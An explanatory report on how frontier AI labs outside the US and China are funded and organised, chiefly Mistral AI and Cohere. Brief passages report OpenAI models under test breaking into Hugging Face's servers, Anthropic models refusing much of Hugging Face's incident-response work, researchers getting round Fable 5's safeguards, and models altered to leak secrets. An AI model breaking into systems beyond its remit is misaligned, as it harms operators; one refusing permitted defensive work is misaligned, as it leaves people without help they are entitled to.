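# How frontier AI labs outside the United States and China are organised

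## What a frontier lab needs, and why countries want one of their own

A frontier lab is an organisation that trains general-purpose AI models at or near the best current capability, or was set up to do so. General-purpose models can write, reason, program and operate other software, unlike systems built for one task such as reading X-rays. The best-known labs are American (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind) or Chinese (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Z.ai). A few organisations elsewhere do similar work or plan to, and they take very different forms: a venture-backed company in Paris, state institutes in Abu Dhabi, Swiss universities that share a national supercomputer, companies and consortia that governments chose by competition, and a proposed lab that several governments would own.

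The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power behind frontier AI, according to the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Governments elsewhere that want to change this usually call their goal "sovereign AI", meaning a country's ability to build, run or control AI systems without a foreign supplier's permission.

### What goes into a lab

A frontier lab needs both chips and the electricity to run them. In *Sovereign by necessity*, Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) examine how far smaller states can build frontier AI capability, using a cluster of 100,000 AI chips as the working unit of the frontier in 2026. Such a cluster costs an estimated three to five billion dollars and needs 130 to 180 megawatts from the grid. Part of that estimate rests on a consultancy's web page, so it is reliable only to an order of magnitude. The power can be harder to get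 than the money, because grid and cooling infrastructure takes years to build.

Capital on this scale comes from investors or very large companies. Anthropic raised $65 billion in one funding round in May 2026. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) puts the expected capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle at more than $700 billion for the year, much of it for AI.

Researchers account for a quarter to half of the cost of developing a model. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) cites the research group MacroPolo, which found that over two-thirds of the leading AI researchers employed in the United States had trained in other countries. A new lab in Europe or Asia can therefore hope to bring some of them home. It may also keep more of the researchers it has. Woodward and Rogoyski cite Stanford University's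 AI Index, which found that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen 89% since 2017.

Training data is among the harder inputs to get. A large model learns from trillions of words of text, and a lab that wants to serve its own country needs enough of that text in the country's languages.

A frontier lab also needs people to test models for dangerous abilities and build safeguards, and they are easy to leave out of a budget. Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on cybersecurity safeguards before it launched its Fable 5 model in June 2026 by moving staff from other teams, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Its own staff, the US government, private testers and Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, spent thousands of hours trying to break those safeguards. A lab with a few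 hundred employees could not do this without stopping other work.

### How much computing a model takes

Training compute is the total arithmetic that goes into training a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single additions or multiplications. Outsiders estimate it in two ways. If they know the model and its data, they use this rule:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

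Parameters, also called weights, are the numbers that a model learns. Tokens are the word fragments into which developers cut text. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Running the token through the model takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more. Many recent models are "mixtures of experts", which use only some of their parameters for any one token, so only the active parameters count.

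If outsiders know the machine instead, they use a second rule:

training compute ≈ chips × seconds × peak speed per chip × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of the chips' peak speed that goes into training. It stays well below 100% because chips wait for data and for one another, and some fail.

A training run might use 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 FLOP per second (roughly that of Nvidia's H100), at 40% utilisation for 90 days. Ninety days are about 7.8 million seconds, so the run would take 10^4 × 7.8 × 10^6 × 10^15 × 0.4, or about 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By the first rule, that would train a model of 300 billion parameters on about 17 trillion tokens. The run would use 21.6 million GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one chip running for one hour, the unit in which public computing centres usually allot time). At an assumed price of two dollars per GPU-hour, it would cost $43 million.

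This would have been a leading run in 2023, but it is small by the standards of 2026. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, puts OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, and EU law still presumes that a model above 10^25 FLOP carries systemic risk. The leading American companies seldom publish their training compute, so it has to be estimated with the second rule. At the same speed and utilisation, 100,000 chips give 3 × 10^26 FLOP in 90 days. Elon Musk's company SpaceXAI has about 550,000 newer chips in its Colossus 2 data centre, by Woodward and Rogoyski's count, and they could pass 10^27 FLOP in the same time. Reaching these figures would require every chip to work only on the training run, but labs also need chips for experiments and for serving customers.

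Training costs rise as runs get larger. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the cost of hardware and energy for a leading model's final training run has risen about 3.5-fold each year since 2020. They put individual training programmes for the 2026 generation in the hundreds of millions of dollars, and on Epoch's trend a single large run will cost more than a billion dollars by 2027. That projection excludes failed experiments and most salaries.

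Reproducing an older model costs far less than matching the newest ones. Better algorithms alone halve the compute needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, and chips are improving too, so a newcomer in 2026 can reproduce for a few million dollars a model that cost tens of millions in 2023. A determined state can always afford last year's model, but the cost of keeping up with the leaders rises every year.

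Britain's most powerful public computer for AI, Isambard-AI in Bristol, is far smaller than the 100,000-chip cluster. It has about 5,400 Nvidia chips and draws about 5 megawatts, while the cluster draws roughly 26 to 36 times as much power. If Isambard-AI were closed to all other researchers and used to train a single model, at the speed and utilisation assumed above, the run of 3 × 10^25 FLOP would take five and a half months and one of 3 × 10^26 FLOP would take four and a half years.

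### Where the best outside model stands

The best-placed model from outside the United States and China is Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral AI. Mistral offered a preview on 6 October 2026 and published the weights on 29 October, making it an open-weight model, which anyone may download and run. *Le Chonk on the Scales* (Maier, 2026) reports that the released version scores 26 on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models independently of their developers.

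The leading models score more than twice that. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026), dated 17 November, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second, both ahead of a Google model at 60. The index gives equal weight to office work, coding, science, and general knowledge and reasoning. Artificial Analysis (2026) keeps most of the test material or the answers private so that developers cannot train on them.

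Large 4 also trails the open models from China. When Artificial Analysis introduced the current version of the index in late October, the best models with published weights, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, each scored 32. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights had yet to be released, scored 46.

Some reports give Large 4 a score of 38. That was the preview's score on an earlier version of the index with different tests, so it cannot be compared with the 26. *Mistral’s new Large 4 trails some Chinese open models in independent tests* (Downing, 2026) reported that Large 4 was the best model from outside the United States and China on that earlier version.

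The second compute rule helps to explain the distance. Mistral trained Large 4 on 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips, and 商傳媒's *Artificial Analysis評測出爐 Mistral Large 4預覽版獲38分* (2026), a Taiwanese news report, says the training took about two months. If each chip peaks at 2.5 × 10^15 FLOP per second and runs at 40% utilisation, the total is about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. This estimate could easily be off by a factor of two, but it suggests that Large 4 used roughly as much compute as GPT-4 did more than three years earlier, and about a fifteenth of what a cluster of 100,000 older chips delivers in 90 days. Progress in algorithms has made Large 4 a much better model than GPT-4, but American and Chinese labs have benefited from that progress too.

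### June 2026

Until the summer of 2026, the security argument for a national lab rested on a largely hypothetical risk that Washington might cut off access to American models. On 9 June Anthropic released its most advanced model in two versions. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and went on general sale, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small number of partners for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to end all access to both versions by foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. The order covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published that evening. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

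The government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who had got round Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find flaws in software. Anthropic replied that its own tests showed much weaker models could find the same flaws, a result it had a clear interest in. It also trained a new filter against the technique. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July. A set of American organisations had already regained access to Mythos 5, while Anthropic was still working with the government on access for its international partners.

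Most users abroad lost access for 19 days to a model that had been on sale for three. Anthropic's other models and those of its competitors stayed available. Woodward and Rogoyski describe businesses that had built the withdrawn models into their production work and had to stop mid-task. Some surely did, but three days is a short time to become dependent on a product. American customers of Fable 5 lost as much as foreign ones.

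The more lasting effect was to show that an official letter can cut off access to a model. Graylin and Rosenwasser call it the first time the United States had applied export controls to an AI model rather than to the chips used to train one. The order took effect at once, with no published criteria and at first no exemption for allies. Customers usually had no contractual remedy, because their supplier was obeying the law. When access to Mythos 5 was restored, American organisations got it first. Woodward and Rogoyski report that France's president responded with a public warning that Europe's governments cannot rely on a model that can become unavailable overnight.

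All this is good evidence that dependence is risky, but weaker evidence that a country needs its own lab. A customer who fears another such order needs a second model that no American official can switch off, and a downloaded open-weight model from any country meets that need. CEPA, a transatlantic affairs think tank, argues that this is one reason Chinese open models appeal to European and Asian customers who now distrust American supply. The substitute also has to be good enough, and a score of 26 is far below the top of the index.

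A domestic lab is still subject to American law if it uses American chips. Brookings gives the example of Noetra, a new Japanese effort to build models for robotics and industry, whose planned cluster of about 27,500 Nvidia chips leaves it exposed to US jurisdiction. But chips already in a data centre keep working after an export ban, so a ban threatens the lab's next model more than the one its customers are using.

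Suppliers quickly saw a chance to win customers. On 13 June Z.ai released an open model, promising borderless access, and the Japanese lab Sakana advertised frontier capability without the risk of export controls. Graylin and Rosenwasser read these launches as responses to the order, but only the marketing can have been a response, because the models would have taken longer to train. The pitch continued into the autumn. *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Mistral was aiming Large 4 at businesses worried about losing access to closed AI.

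### Other ways to get the same security

Analysts writing for the "middle powers" (countries other than the United States and China with substantial wealth, research or industry) mostly advise them not to try to catch up with the leaders. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) suggests four alternatives: specialise in part of the supply chain, align with one of the two powers, share the effort with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers.

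Aligning means negotiating for access. The United Arab Emirates did this by trading capital, energy and limits on its cooperation with China for American chips and models. A February paper from Chatham House recommends putting such bargains into bilateral agreements that state what access a country gets and when the other side may suspend it. Events in June supported its advice to seek these commitments from governments, since a promise from Anthropic would not have protected access against the government order on the evening of 12 June. Woodward and Rogoyski, writing after the order, still include negotiated guarantees in their strategy. But a government that can issue such an order overnight can also suspend an agreement.

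Adapting open models is the cheapest option. Woodward and Rogoyski roughly estimate that a country can fine-tune an open-weight model for its own language for less than ten million dollars. Domestic computers to run such models for government and critical infrastructure cost from tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions. Singapore's national model, for example, builds on Qwen, from the Chinese company Alibaba. Brookings likewise sees little commercial case for training another general-purpose model from scratch when the weights of near-frontier Chinese models cost almost nothing.

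The objection to relying on open-weight models is that someone has to keep publishing them. Beijing could stop its companies from releasing their next generation, and in July 2026 Washington was reportedly considering limits on access to Chinese ones. Woodward and Rogoyski answer that a government should keep its own copy of the weights, and the machines to run them, rather than count on the download staying available.

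A country can specialise in something that others need. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Chatham House suggests that countries with strengths of this kind trade them for guaranteed long-term access to models or computing. Brookings, by contrast, warns that if Europe, Japan and South Korea used their positions to apply pressure, they would provoke the confrontation they want to avoid. It prefers specialising in industrial AI for hospitals, power grids, railways and ports, where buyers care who controls the system and will pay for it. Brookings also favours pooling the most expensive work, such as large training runs. Pooling can extend to a jointly owned lab, which Belfield proposed in 2024 with the United States in the lead.

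Each of these courses leaves a country relying on someone else to train the models. Woodward and Rogoyski think that no state outside the two leaders is credibly on the way to independent frontier capability, but they also say that money alone does not buy the leading labs' know-how. This is probably the best remaining argument for a national lab. If open models stopped being released, a country with people who had trained a large model could carry on from where it was, unlike one that had only adapted other people's models. Whether this insurance is worth hundreds of millions a year depends on the lab, and four questions cover most of what matters.

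Who owns and governs a lab matters because an owner can sell it. Britain's DeepMind, for example, has belonged to Google since 2014. The source of funding matters too, because venture capital, state subsidies and grants of GPU-hours on public machines run out at different times and come with different demands. Where a lab gets its researchers and chips determines which foreign decisions could still stop its work. It also matters what the lab releases and who tests it beforehand, because many of these labs publish their models' weights and cannot withdraw them once others have downloaded them.

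## Mistral AI: a venture-backed company that builds its own data centres

Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind to found Mistral AI in Paris in April 2023 with Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who both came from Meta. All three had studied at leading French schools and then worked for American companies, according to École Polytechnique's *Mistral, an AI gem co-founded by two X graduates, doubles its valuation* (2025). The company had 15 employees when it took on its first customer, the bank BNP Paribas, in 2023. By May 2026 it had 1,000, according to VentureBeat. Franzen (2026), in *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model*, reports that Lample, now chief scientist, has expanded the science team from three people to about 300.

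Mistral started as a European rival to OpenAI. It still trains models from scratch, but it also runs data centres and adapts models for banks and manufacturers. Critics say it has stopped competing with the leading labs.

### Who owns it

Mistral raised €3 billion in September 2026 at a post-money valuation of more than €21 billion. *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier*, published by Mistral, calls this Series D the largest equity round ever completed by a European technology company. Samsung Electronics invested the most. The co-leads were PSG Equity, an existing shareholder, and the Scaleup Europe Fund, which the European Commission launched and the investment firm EQT manages. A year earlier, ASML had supplied €1.3 billion of the €1.7 billion Mistral raised in its Series C, at a valuation of €11.7 billion.

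The €3 billion bought about 14% of Mistral. European investors supplied half of the money, according to Journal du Net's *Mistral lève trois milliards d'euros et se valorise 21,3 milliards d'euros* (2026), so Samsung invested at most €1.5 billion, for about 7%. ASML, which held 11% after the Series C, is probably still the largest outside shareholder. Its share would have fallen only to about 9.5% if it had bought nothing in 2026, and it did take part. ASML also has influence through its finance chief, Roger Dassen, who gained a seat on Mistral's strategic committee, as Capital Brief reported, and through a long-term agreement, announced in ASML (2025), to explore using Mistral's models in its products, research and operations.

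Mistral's founders had the most power in 2025. Each owned a larger stake than ASML, according to Aruco, and Mistral told AFP, in a report carried by Columbia Gorge News, that together they kept majority control. That could mean a majority of the shares or only of the votes, and the Series D may have changed that control. Journal du Net says that Europeans now hold two-thirds of the capital and three-quarters of the votes on the board. The founders presumably count among these Europeans, so the figures reveal little about how much power outside investors have. But with only a quarter of the votes, non-European board members could not push through a sale like DeepMind's to Google on their own.

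Public bodies also hold shares. Bpifrance, the French public investment bank, was already a shareholder before the Series C and invested again in 2026, when the Grand Duchy of Luxembourg joined as an investor.

### How it earns money

Companies pay Mistral to use its models online or, as most customers do, to run them on their own machines. They also pay for tools and for help using them. Forge lets a customer train a model further on its own documents and data, Studio is for building software agents, and Vibe is for coding and office work. Fortune (2025) listed the insurer Axa, the food company Mars and the network-equipment maker Cisco among the early business customers. By September 2026 Mistral counted more than 125 large companies as customers, including Airbus and HSBC.

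Mistral's industrial work extends beyond language models. w.media's *Mistral announces AI data center expansion plans, forays into industrial AI engineering* describes its purchase of Emmi AI, whose models learn from the results of physics simulations and then replace parts of the slow calculation. Airbus, BMW and ASML are partners in this work. Mistral also supplies the French armed forces (Invezz, 2026) and lists NATO and more than 20 national government bodies as users.

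In February 2026 Mensch said Mistral's annualised revenue was more than $400 million, up from $20 million a year earlier, according to PYMNTS's *Mistral Pushes EU AI Freedom as Revenues Top $400 Million*. Annualised revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12, so the company was taking in about $33 million a month. Revenue for 2025 was $200 million, according to a Forbes profile summarised in Tech Jack Solutions' *Mistral AI Reportedly Valued at $14B After $200M in 2025 Revenue*.

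The target for 2026 is less clear. Mistral says it aims for €1 billion in revenue, which Journal du Net takes to mean the financial year. But Forbes reported a goal of $80 million a month by December. If monthly revenue grew steadily from $33 million in January to $80 million in December, the year's total would be about $680 million (€580 million). Either Mensch raised the target between the two statements, or the billion is an annualised rate for the end of the year. Even €1 billion would be small next to the figure of just over 25 billion that Journal du Net gives for OpenAI.

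### From shared supercomputers to its own machines

Mistral had some help from public computers at the start. When it released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, it thanked the operators of Leonardo, a supercomputer in Italy that belongs to EuroHPC, the joint undertaking through which the EU and participating states buy and share supercomputers. It also thanked CoreWeave, an American company that rents out AI chips. The acknowledgement does not show how much each contributed, so the public share may have been small. Time on a shared machine is cheap for a young company, but the company has to queue with other researchers and cannot run a round-the-clock service for paying customers there.

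By December 2025 Mistral was training on a much larger scale, using 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips for its Large 3 model. In 2026 it trained Large 4 on its own cluster in France, which draws 10 megawatts.

A much larger installation is due at Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris. Seven banks lent $830 million for 13,800 Nvidia chips there, or about $60,000 per chip, including installation and running costs. Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks, describes the loan as Europe's first "limited recourse" financing of AI chips. Lenders in such a loan rely mainly on the project for repayment and have only a restricted claim on the rest of the company if the project fails. The banks therefore carry part of the risk that the chips arrive late or lose their value early.

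| Capacity | Chips | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 MW in France | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell | Working; Mistral trained Large 4 on it |
| 44 MW in total, with Bruyères-le-Châtel | 13,800 Nvidia GB300 at that site | Start planned for the second quarter of 2026; full operation unconfirmed |
| 200 MW across Europe | Not specified | Goal for the end of 2027 |
| Up to 1,000 MW (1 gigawatt) | Not specified | Goal for 2030 |

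In mid-2026 NVIDIA still described the 44-megawatt data centre as under construction. The 10-megawatt cluster may be its first part, and is the best evidence of how much capacity Mistral can already use. Mistral plans more capacity in Sweden, where it announced a €1.2 billion investment in February.

All the chips named so far come from Nvidia, which also owns shares in Mistral. Building in Europe frees the company from American cloud providers, but American export rules could still halt its expansion.

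Public support for Mistral now includes loans. Bpifrance, already a shareholder, is one of the seven banks, and so is La Banque Postale, which belongs to the state-owned postal group. The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, is considering a larger loan of about €1 billion towards a €3 billion computing project in France and Sweden, according to its *TECH-EU MISTRAL AI GPU PROJECT FINANCING* (2026). The bank was appraising the loan in July and had not approved it. Its case for lending is that European companies invest too little in such infrastructure because the upfront cost is high, and both demand and the useful life of the chips are uncertain.

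### Selling capacity before building it

Mistral plans to deal with uncertain demand by selling the capacity in advance. It described the plan on 11 August 2026 in *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI*.

A customer commits to spending a certain amount over several years. Mistral converts the commitment into "European Compute Units", which the customer can later exchange for any of Mistral's computing products, from bare chips to managed services. The customer can therefore sign without knowing what it will want to run in 2029. Mistral adds up the commitments to decide how much to build and where, and can show them to lenders as evidence of future income. When a data centre opens, customers start using their units there.

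*Five of Europe's biggest companies just bought compute Mistral has not built* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that five organisations have signed up: the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the French shipping group CMA CGM, the French state financial institution Caisse des Dépôts, and ASML. Lacroix, Mistral's chief technology officer, has said that partners commit for around five years and cannot leave early.

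Stanciuc concludes that the buyers bear the risk of late delivery. The size of that risk depends on when their payments start and what compensation they get for delays. Mistral also bears risk, because it has to borrow and build while relying on five customers. If newer chips make Mistral's look expensive before the contracts end, it will struggle to renew the contracts at the same price.

The list of buyers is also weaker evidence of demand than it looks. ASML is Mistral's largest outside shareholder or close to it, and Stanciuc points out that outsiders learn less about the open market from an investor's order. Caisse des Dépôts is part-owner of Bpifrance, so the French state is now a shareholder, a lender and a customer. Amadeus and Capgemini are better evidence, since neither is listed as a Series D investor, though Capgemini will presumably resell much of its capacity to clients.

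A full gigawatt of capacity would cost far more than Mistral has raised. Woodward and Rogoyski's estimate for a cluster of 100,000 chips implies a cost of between $17 billion and $38 billion. Advance sales could make loans on that scale possible, but five contracts are unlikely to be enough.

A gigawatt would be a hundred times the power that Large 4 needed. At the same ratio of chips to power, it would run about 380,000 chips, fewer than SpaceXAI has in Colossus 2 today. Mistral could not use all of them for research, because customers will have paid for many of them in advance. The 2027 goal of 200 megawatts matters more for Mistral's next models. That would power roughly 76,000 chips of the current kind, enough for a training cluster on the scale that the leading labs used in 2026.

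### What it publishes and what it keeps

Mistral made its name with open weights, but it has not always published its best model. It released the weights of Large 2 in 2024 under a licence that allowed only research and non-commercial use (Willison, *Mistral Large 2*), so businesses had to use the paid service. In May 2025 it withheld the weights of Medium 3, although customers could still install the model on their own machines (Willison, 2025, *Medium is the new large*). That December it released Large 3 and three smaller models under Apache 2.0, a standard licence that allows almost any use (Mistral, 2025).

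Large 4 falls between these policies. Anyone may download the weights, change them and use them commercially, but Maier points out that a company offering the model as a service needs a separate licence from Mistral. The restriction protects Mistral's cloud business, since a larger provider could otherwise sell access to Large 4 for less than Mistral charges. Mistral also has a version with fewer safeguards, which it offers only to vetted partners, mainly in cybersecurity.

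The release is open-weight but not fully open, because a fully open release would also include the training code and either the training data or a way to rebuild it. Mensch told Fortune in 2025 that the company keeps some trade secrets because of the way it works with customers. Mistral sells custom training, which gives it a reason to keep its training methods private.

TIME (2026) describes Mistral's openness as a business strategy, which fits the company's record of tightening and loosening its licences according to what it was selling at the time. That record does not oblige Mistral to publish its next flagship model.

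### How good Large 4 is

Large 4 has about a trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active for each token. It scores 26 on the Intelligence Index and ranks tenth of the 23 models that Maier compares.

It does better at programming, scoring 48% on Artificial Analysis's Coding Agent Index, which measures how well models complete whole software tasks. Mistral calls this effectively tied with GLM-5.3, the leading open model, and says that Large 4 uses 47% fewer tokens per task. Much of the improvement came after the preview, when Mistral spent three more weeks on reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, gets feedback and learns to favour what works. Large 4's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, another test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 scores 60.9% on the same test, according to Nolan.

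Human graders in blind comparisons produced a similar ranking. They preferred Large 4's code to GLM-5.3's on 64% of prompts, but to Claude Opus 5.5's on only 22%.

Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice president of science, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity, but Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index shows Large 4 at 51% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 57%. Mistral also advertises a score of 82%, the highest of any model, on a test in which a model must reproduce a real software flaw and then repair it. Mistral explains that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra score near zero on this test because they refuse the task, so Maier reads the result as partly a measure of refusal policy.

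For a security team, though, a model that refuses a task is as little help as one that fails at it. In July 2026, OpenAI models under test broke into the servers of Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open models. Hugging Face's staff tried to use Anthropic's models in their response, but the models refused much of the work, so the staff switched to an open model from the Chinese lab Z.ai. The incident supports Mistral's case for open models in security work, but it also shows that Mistral has to compete with Z.ai there.

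The preview cost over four times as much per task as comparably capable open models, according to Artificial Analysis, and LeMagIT's *Open weight : Mistral Large 4 frôle les performances des grands modèles chinois* (2026) called its running cost the model's biggest fault. The final version uses fewer tokens, so the difference has probably shrunk.

### Hosting Chinese models

Under the August plan, Mistral also opened its platform to other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from Z.ai. Customers can run it on the same machines as Mistral's own models, with the same choice of region and service guarantees. Mistral says businesses now use several models for different kinds of work and want them in one place.

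In October Stock argued against relying on such models, telling Nolan that China might restrict their export and that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Hosting in Europe protects access to models already downloaded and keeps customers' data off servers in China, but it doesn't remove behaviour hidden in a model's weights. If Mistral takes that risk seriously, it should tell customers how it checks GLM-5.2 before offering it.

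Offering Chinese open models makes commercial sense for Mistral. They score higher than Mistral's own models on general tests, and a cloud provider that refused to carry them would lose customers to one that offered them. Mistral can now earn money from computing even when a customer prefers another company's model. This makes the company safer, but it also means that a good part of its business no longer depends on having a leading model.

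### Whether it has left the race

*Qu'est-il advenu de la startup française Mistral AI ?*, an article on the French developers' site Developpez.com, argues that Mistral went from competing with OpenAI to supplying European digital sovereignty because it lacked the computing power and money to keep up with American and Chinese companies. Mistral's purchase of Emmi AI, its advance sale of computing power and its hosting of a competitor's model all fit this account.

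Mensch replied at the company's summit in Paris in May that an AI provider has to "own the full stack" to put AI to work in large businesses. On this view, the data centres and engineers are part of the product. Mistral also describes itself as the only AI company in the world that builds open models, the infrastructure under them and the products on top, though Google and Alibaba also do all three. Stock responded by pointing to Large 4, which he called a turning point for Europe. He said Europe could now build an ecosystem around foundation models as well as applications, and that Mistral had trained Large 4 on a cluster a fraction of the size of its competitors'. Lample told Franzen that larger models would follow.

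About 300 of Mistral's roughly 1,000 staff are scientists, so research is a large part of the business. The cluster used to train Large 4 has about three times the peak speed of the one used for Large 3, which came out ten months earlier. The cost of the leading labs' training runs is rising at close to the same pace, so the gap between Mistral and those labs is staying roughly the same.

Lack of money is a weaker explanation than it was. Two months on 3,800 chips comes to about 5.5 million GPU-hours. At an assumed $3 or $4 an hour for these newer chips, the run cost $16 million to $22 million, less than 1% of the Series D. Failed experiments and salaries would add a good deal, but the company could afford a run ten times as large. It does not yet have enough chips to finish one quickly. A run that size would take 20 months on the Large 4 cluster, or between five and six months on all 13,800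 chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel.

FrenchWeb's *MISTRAL veut peser dans l’industrie de l'IA* (2026) takes a middle position. It says Large 4 is a big enough advance to give hope that Mistral can stay in the race, but that the harder task is making research, infrastructure and applications support one another without taking on the burdens of all three. That race is narrower than it was in 2023. Lample places Large 4 at the frontier of open-weight models, where its main competitors are Chinese. The critics are right that Mistral no longer competes with the best closed models on general ability.

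Mistral has promised the chips at Bruyères-le-Châtel both to its own researchers and to paying customers, so how it divides them will show its priorities. A training run that used all of them for six months would leave no capacity at the site to sell during that time.

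## Cohere and LawZero: a subsidised company and a safety non-profit in Canada

Canada's two labs have almost opposite aims. Cohere, a company in Toronto, sells language models to businesses and governments. The Canadian state has subsidised it and agreed to buy shares in it. LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, is funded by donations. It is trying to build an AI that has no goals and can check the actions of AIs that do.

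Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, co-wrote the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, the design used in almost all large language models. He founded Cohere in 2019 with Ivan Zhang and Nick Frosst. Yoshua Bengio, who launched LawZero in June 2025, shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks.

### What Cohere sells

Cohere charges for access to its Command language models and to North, a workplace system in which AI agents search a company's documents and carry out tasks. It also has smaller models for search, translation and reading documents. Customers can run the software on their own machines, including ones with no internet connection, and banks and ministries will often accept a somewhat weaker model for this option. Cohere's customers include the Canadian banks RBC and TD, Bell Canada and Fujitsu.

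This market favours models that are cheap to install. Command A, Cohere's flagship model of March 2025, had 111 billion parameters and ran on two Nvidia data-centre chips, which a mid-sized company can afford.

Cohere published the weights of Command A and its predecessors, Command R and R+, under a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. Researchers may download and alter these models, but businesses have to pay. Deutscher (2026), in *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*, describes the Command series as open source, which overstates how open those three models are. In *North Mini Code*, Cohere calls a smaller model, with 30 billion parameters, its first open-source model for agentic coding.

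Deutscher puts Cohere's 2025 revenue at $240 million. Other coverage treats that figure as annual recurring revenue, an annualised rate for subscriptions. *'Frontier fatalism'* (Dina, 2026) reports that recurring revenue grew by more than 165% in the year to the end of September 2026. If recurring revenue was $240 million at the end of 2025, it was presumably lower in September 2025, which would put the September 2026 rate below about $640 million. Mistral's reported goal of $80 million a month by December, or $960 million a year, would be higher.

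Cohere also says its customer count rose 20-fold in a year, to 300. That implies only 15 customers in 2025, so the company is probably counting just its larger contracts.

### The merger with Aleph Alpha

Aleph Alpha, in Heidelberg, began as Germany's answer to OpenAI. It later switched from large language models to specialised business applications, according to Mukherjee and Pasquini. It still trains smaller language models. The news agency dpa-AFX reported in *Aleph Alpha* (2026) that the company had released a language model, Kolibri, for public administration and industry. Its customers include Deutsche Bank, SAP and Bosch, and it hosts its models entirely in Europe, according to ITPro's *Cohere's Aleph Alpha merger could create a transatlantic sovereign AI powerhouse*.

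In February 2026, Canadian and German ministers signed a declaration on AI cooperation and launched a "Sovereign Technology Alliance" (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). The companies announced their plan to combine ten weeks later and signed a definitive agreement on 16 September.

The companies publicly call their deal a merger, but a source told the Canadian technology site BetaKit that Cohere, as the larger company, was buying Aleph Alpha (Riehl 2026, *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha*). The reported share split supports the source's account, with Cohere's shareholders getting about 90% of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10%. At the reported value of $20 billion, the owners of Aleph Alpha, which had raised about $126 million in venture capital, would receive shares worth about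 $2 billion.

That is a high price for a company that had stopped competing to build large models, but Cohere also gets a strong position in Germany and a wealthy backer. Schwarz Group, which owns the supermarket chains Lidl and Kaufland and runs a cloud business, was a shareholder in Aleph Alpha and pledged €500 million to Cohere's next funding round as part of the deal. Because Schwarz had an interest in both companies, the share split is not reliable evidence of the price that two independent parties would have agreed.

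The combined company keeps Cohere's name and will have more than 1,000 employees, headquarters in Toronto and Berlin, and a research centre in Heidelberg. Samuel Weinbach, a co-founder of Aleph Alpha, becomes chief research officer, and Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, becomes chief operating officer.

In September the deal still needed regulators' approval. On 13 November Cohere listed Aleph Alpha among four acquisitions it had completed in 2026. The list is one sentence in an announcement about two other purchases, the security company AISLE and the team behind the code-review tool cubic, and it gives no closing date for Aleph Alpha. The merger has probably closed, but that sentence is weak evidence.

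### What Canada bought

On 29 October 2026 Cohere announced the first close of a Series E round, which it hopes will reach C$7 billion at a valuation of C$35.7 billion. Schwarz is leading the round. Bell's venture arm and the Canadian government are new investors, while Nvidia and Prosperity7, the venture arm of Saudi Arabia's state oil company, had invested before. Cohere has not disclosed how much of the C$7 billion it has secured, but its finance chief told Bloomberg the first close includes "most of it".

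The Canadian government has agreed to invest up to C$1.6 billion. Bloomberg's valuation of $20.5 billion excludes the new money, and adding a full $5 billion round brings it to about the same as Cohere's figure of C$35.7 billion. At that valuation, Canada would own about 4.5% of the company if it invests the full C$1.6 billion. Schwarz's contribution would buy about 2.4%, on top of whatever it receives for its Aleph Alpha shares.

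The Canadian prime minister's announcement, *Canada announces landmark investment in Cohere to scale secure, sovereign AI* (2026), calls the government's investment commercial. In *Why Canada invested in Cohere* (Soltys, 2026), Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, says equity stakes are also part of a strategy to stop successful AI companies from leaving. These aims could conflict if an American buyer made a very high offer, which a commercial investor would welcome but a government trying to keep Cohere in Canada would want to refuse.

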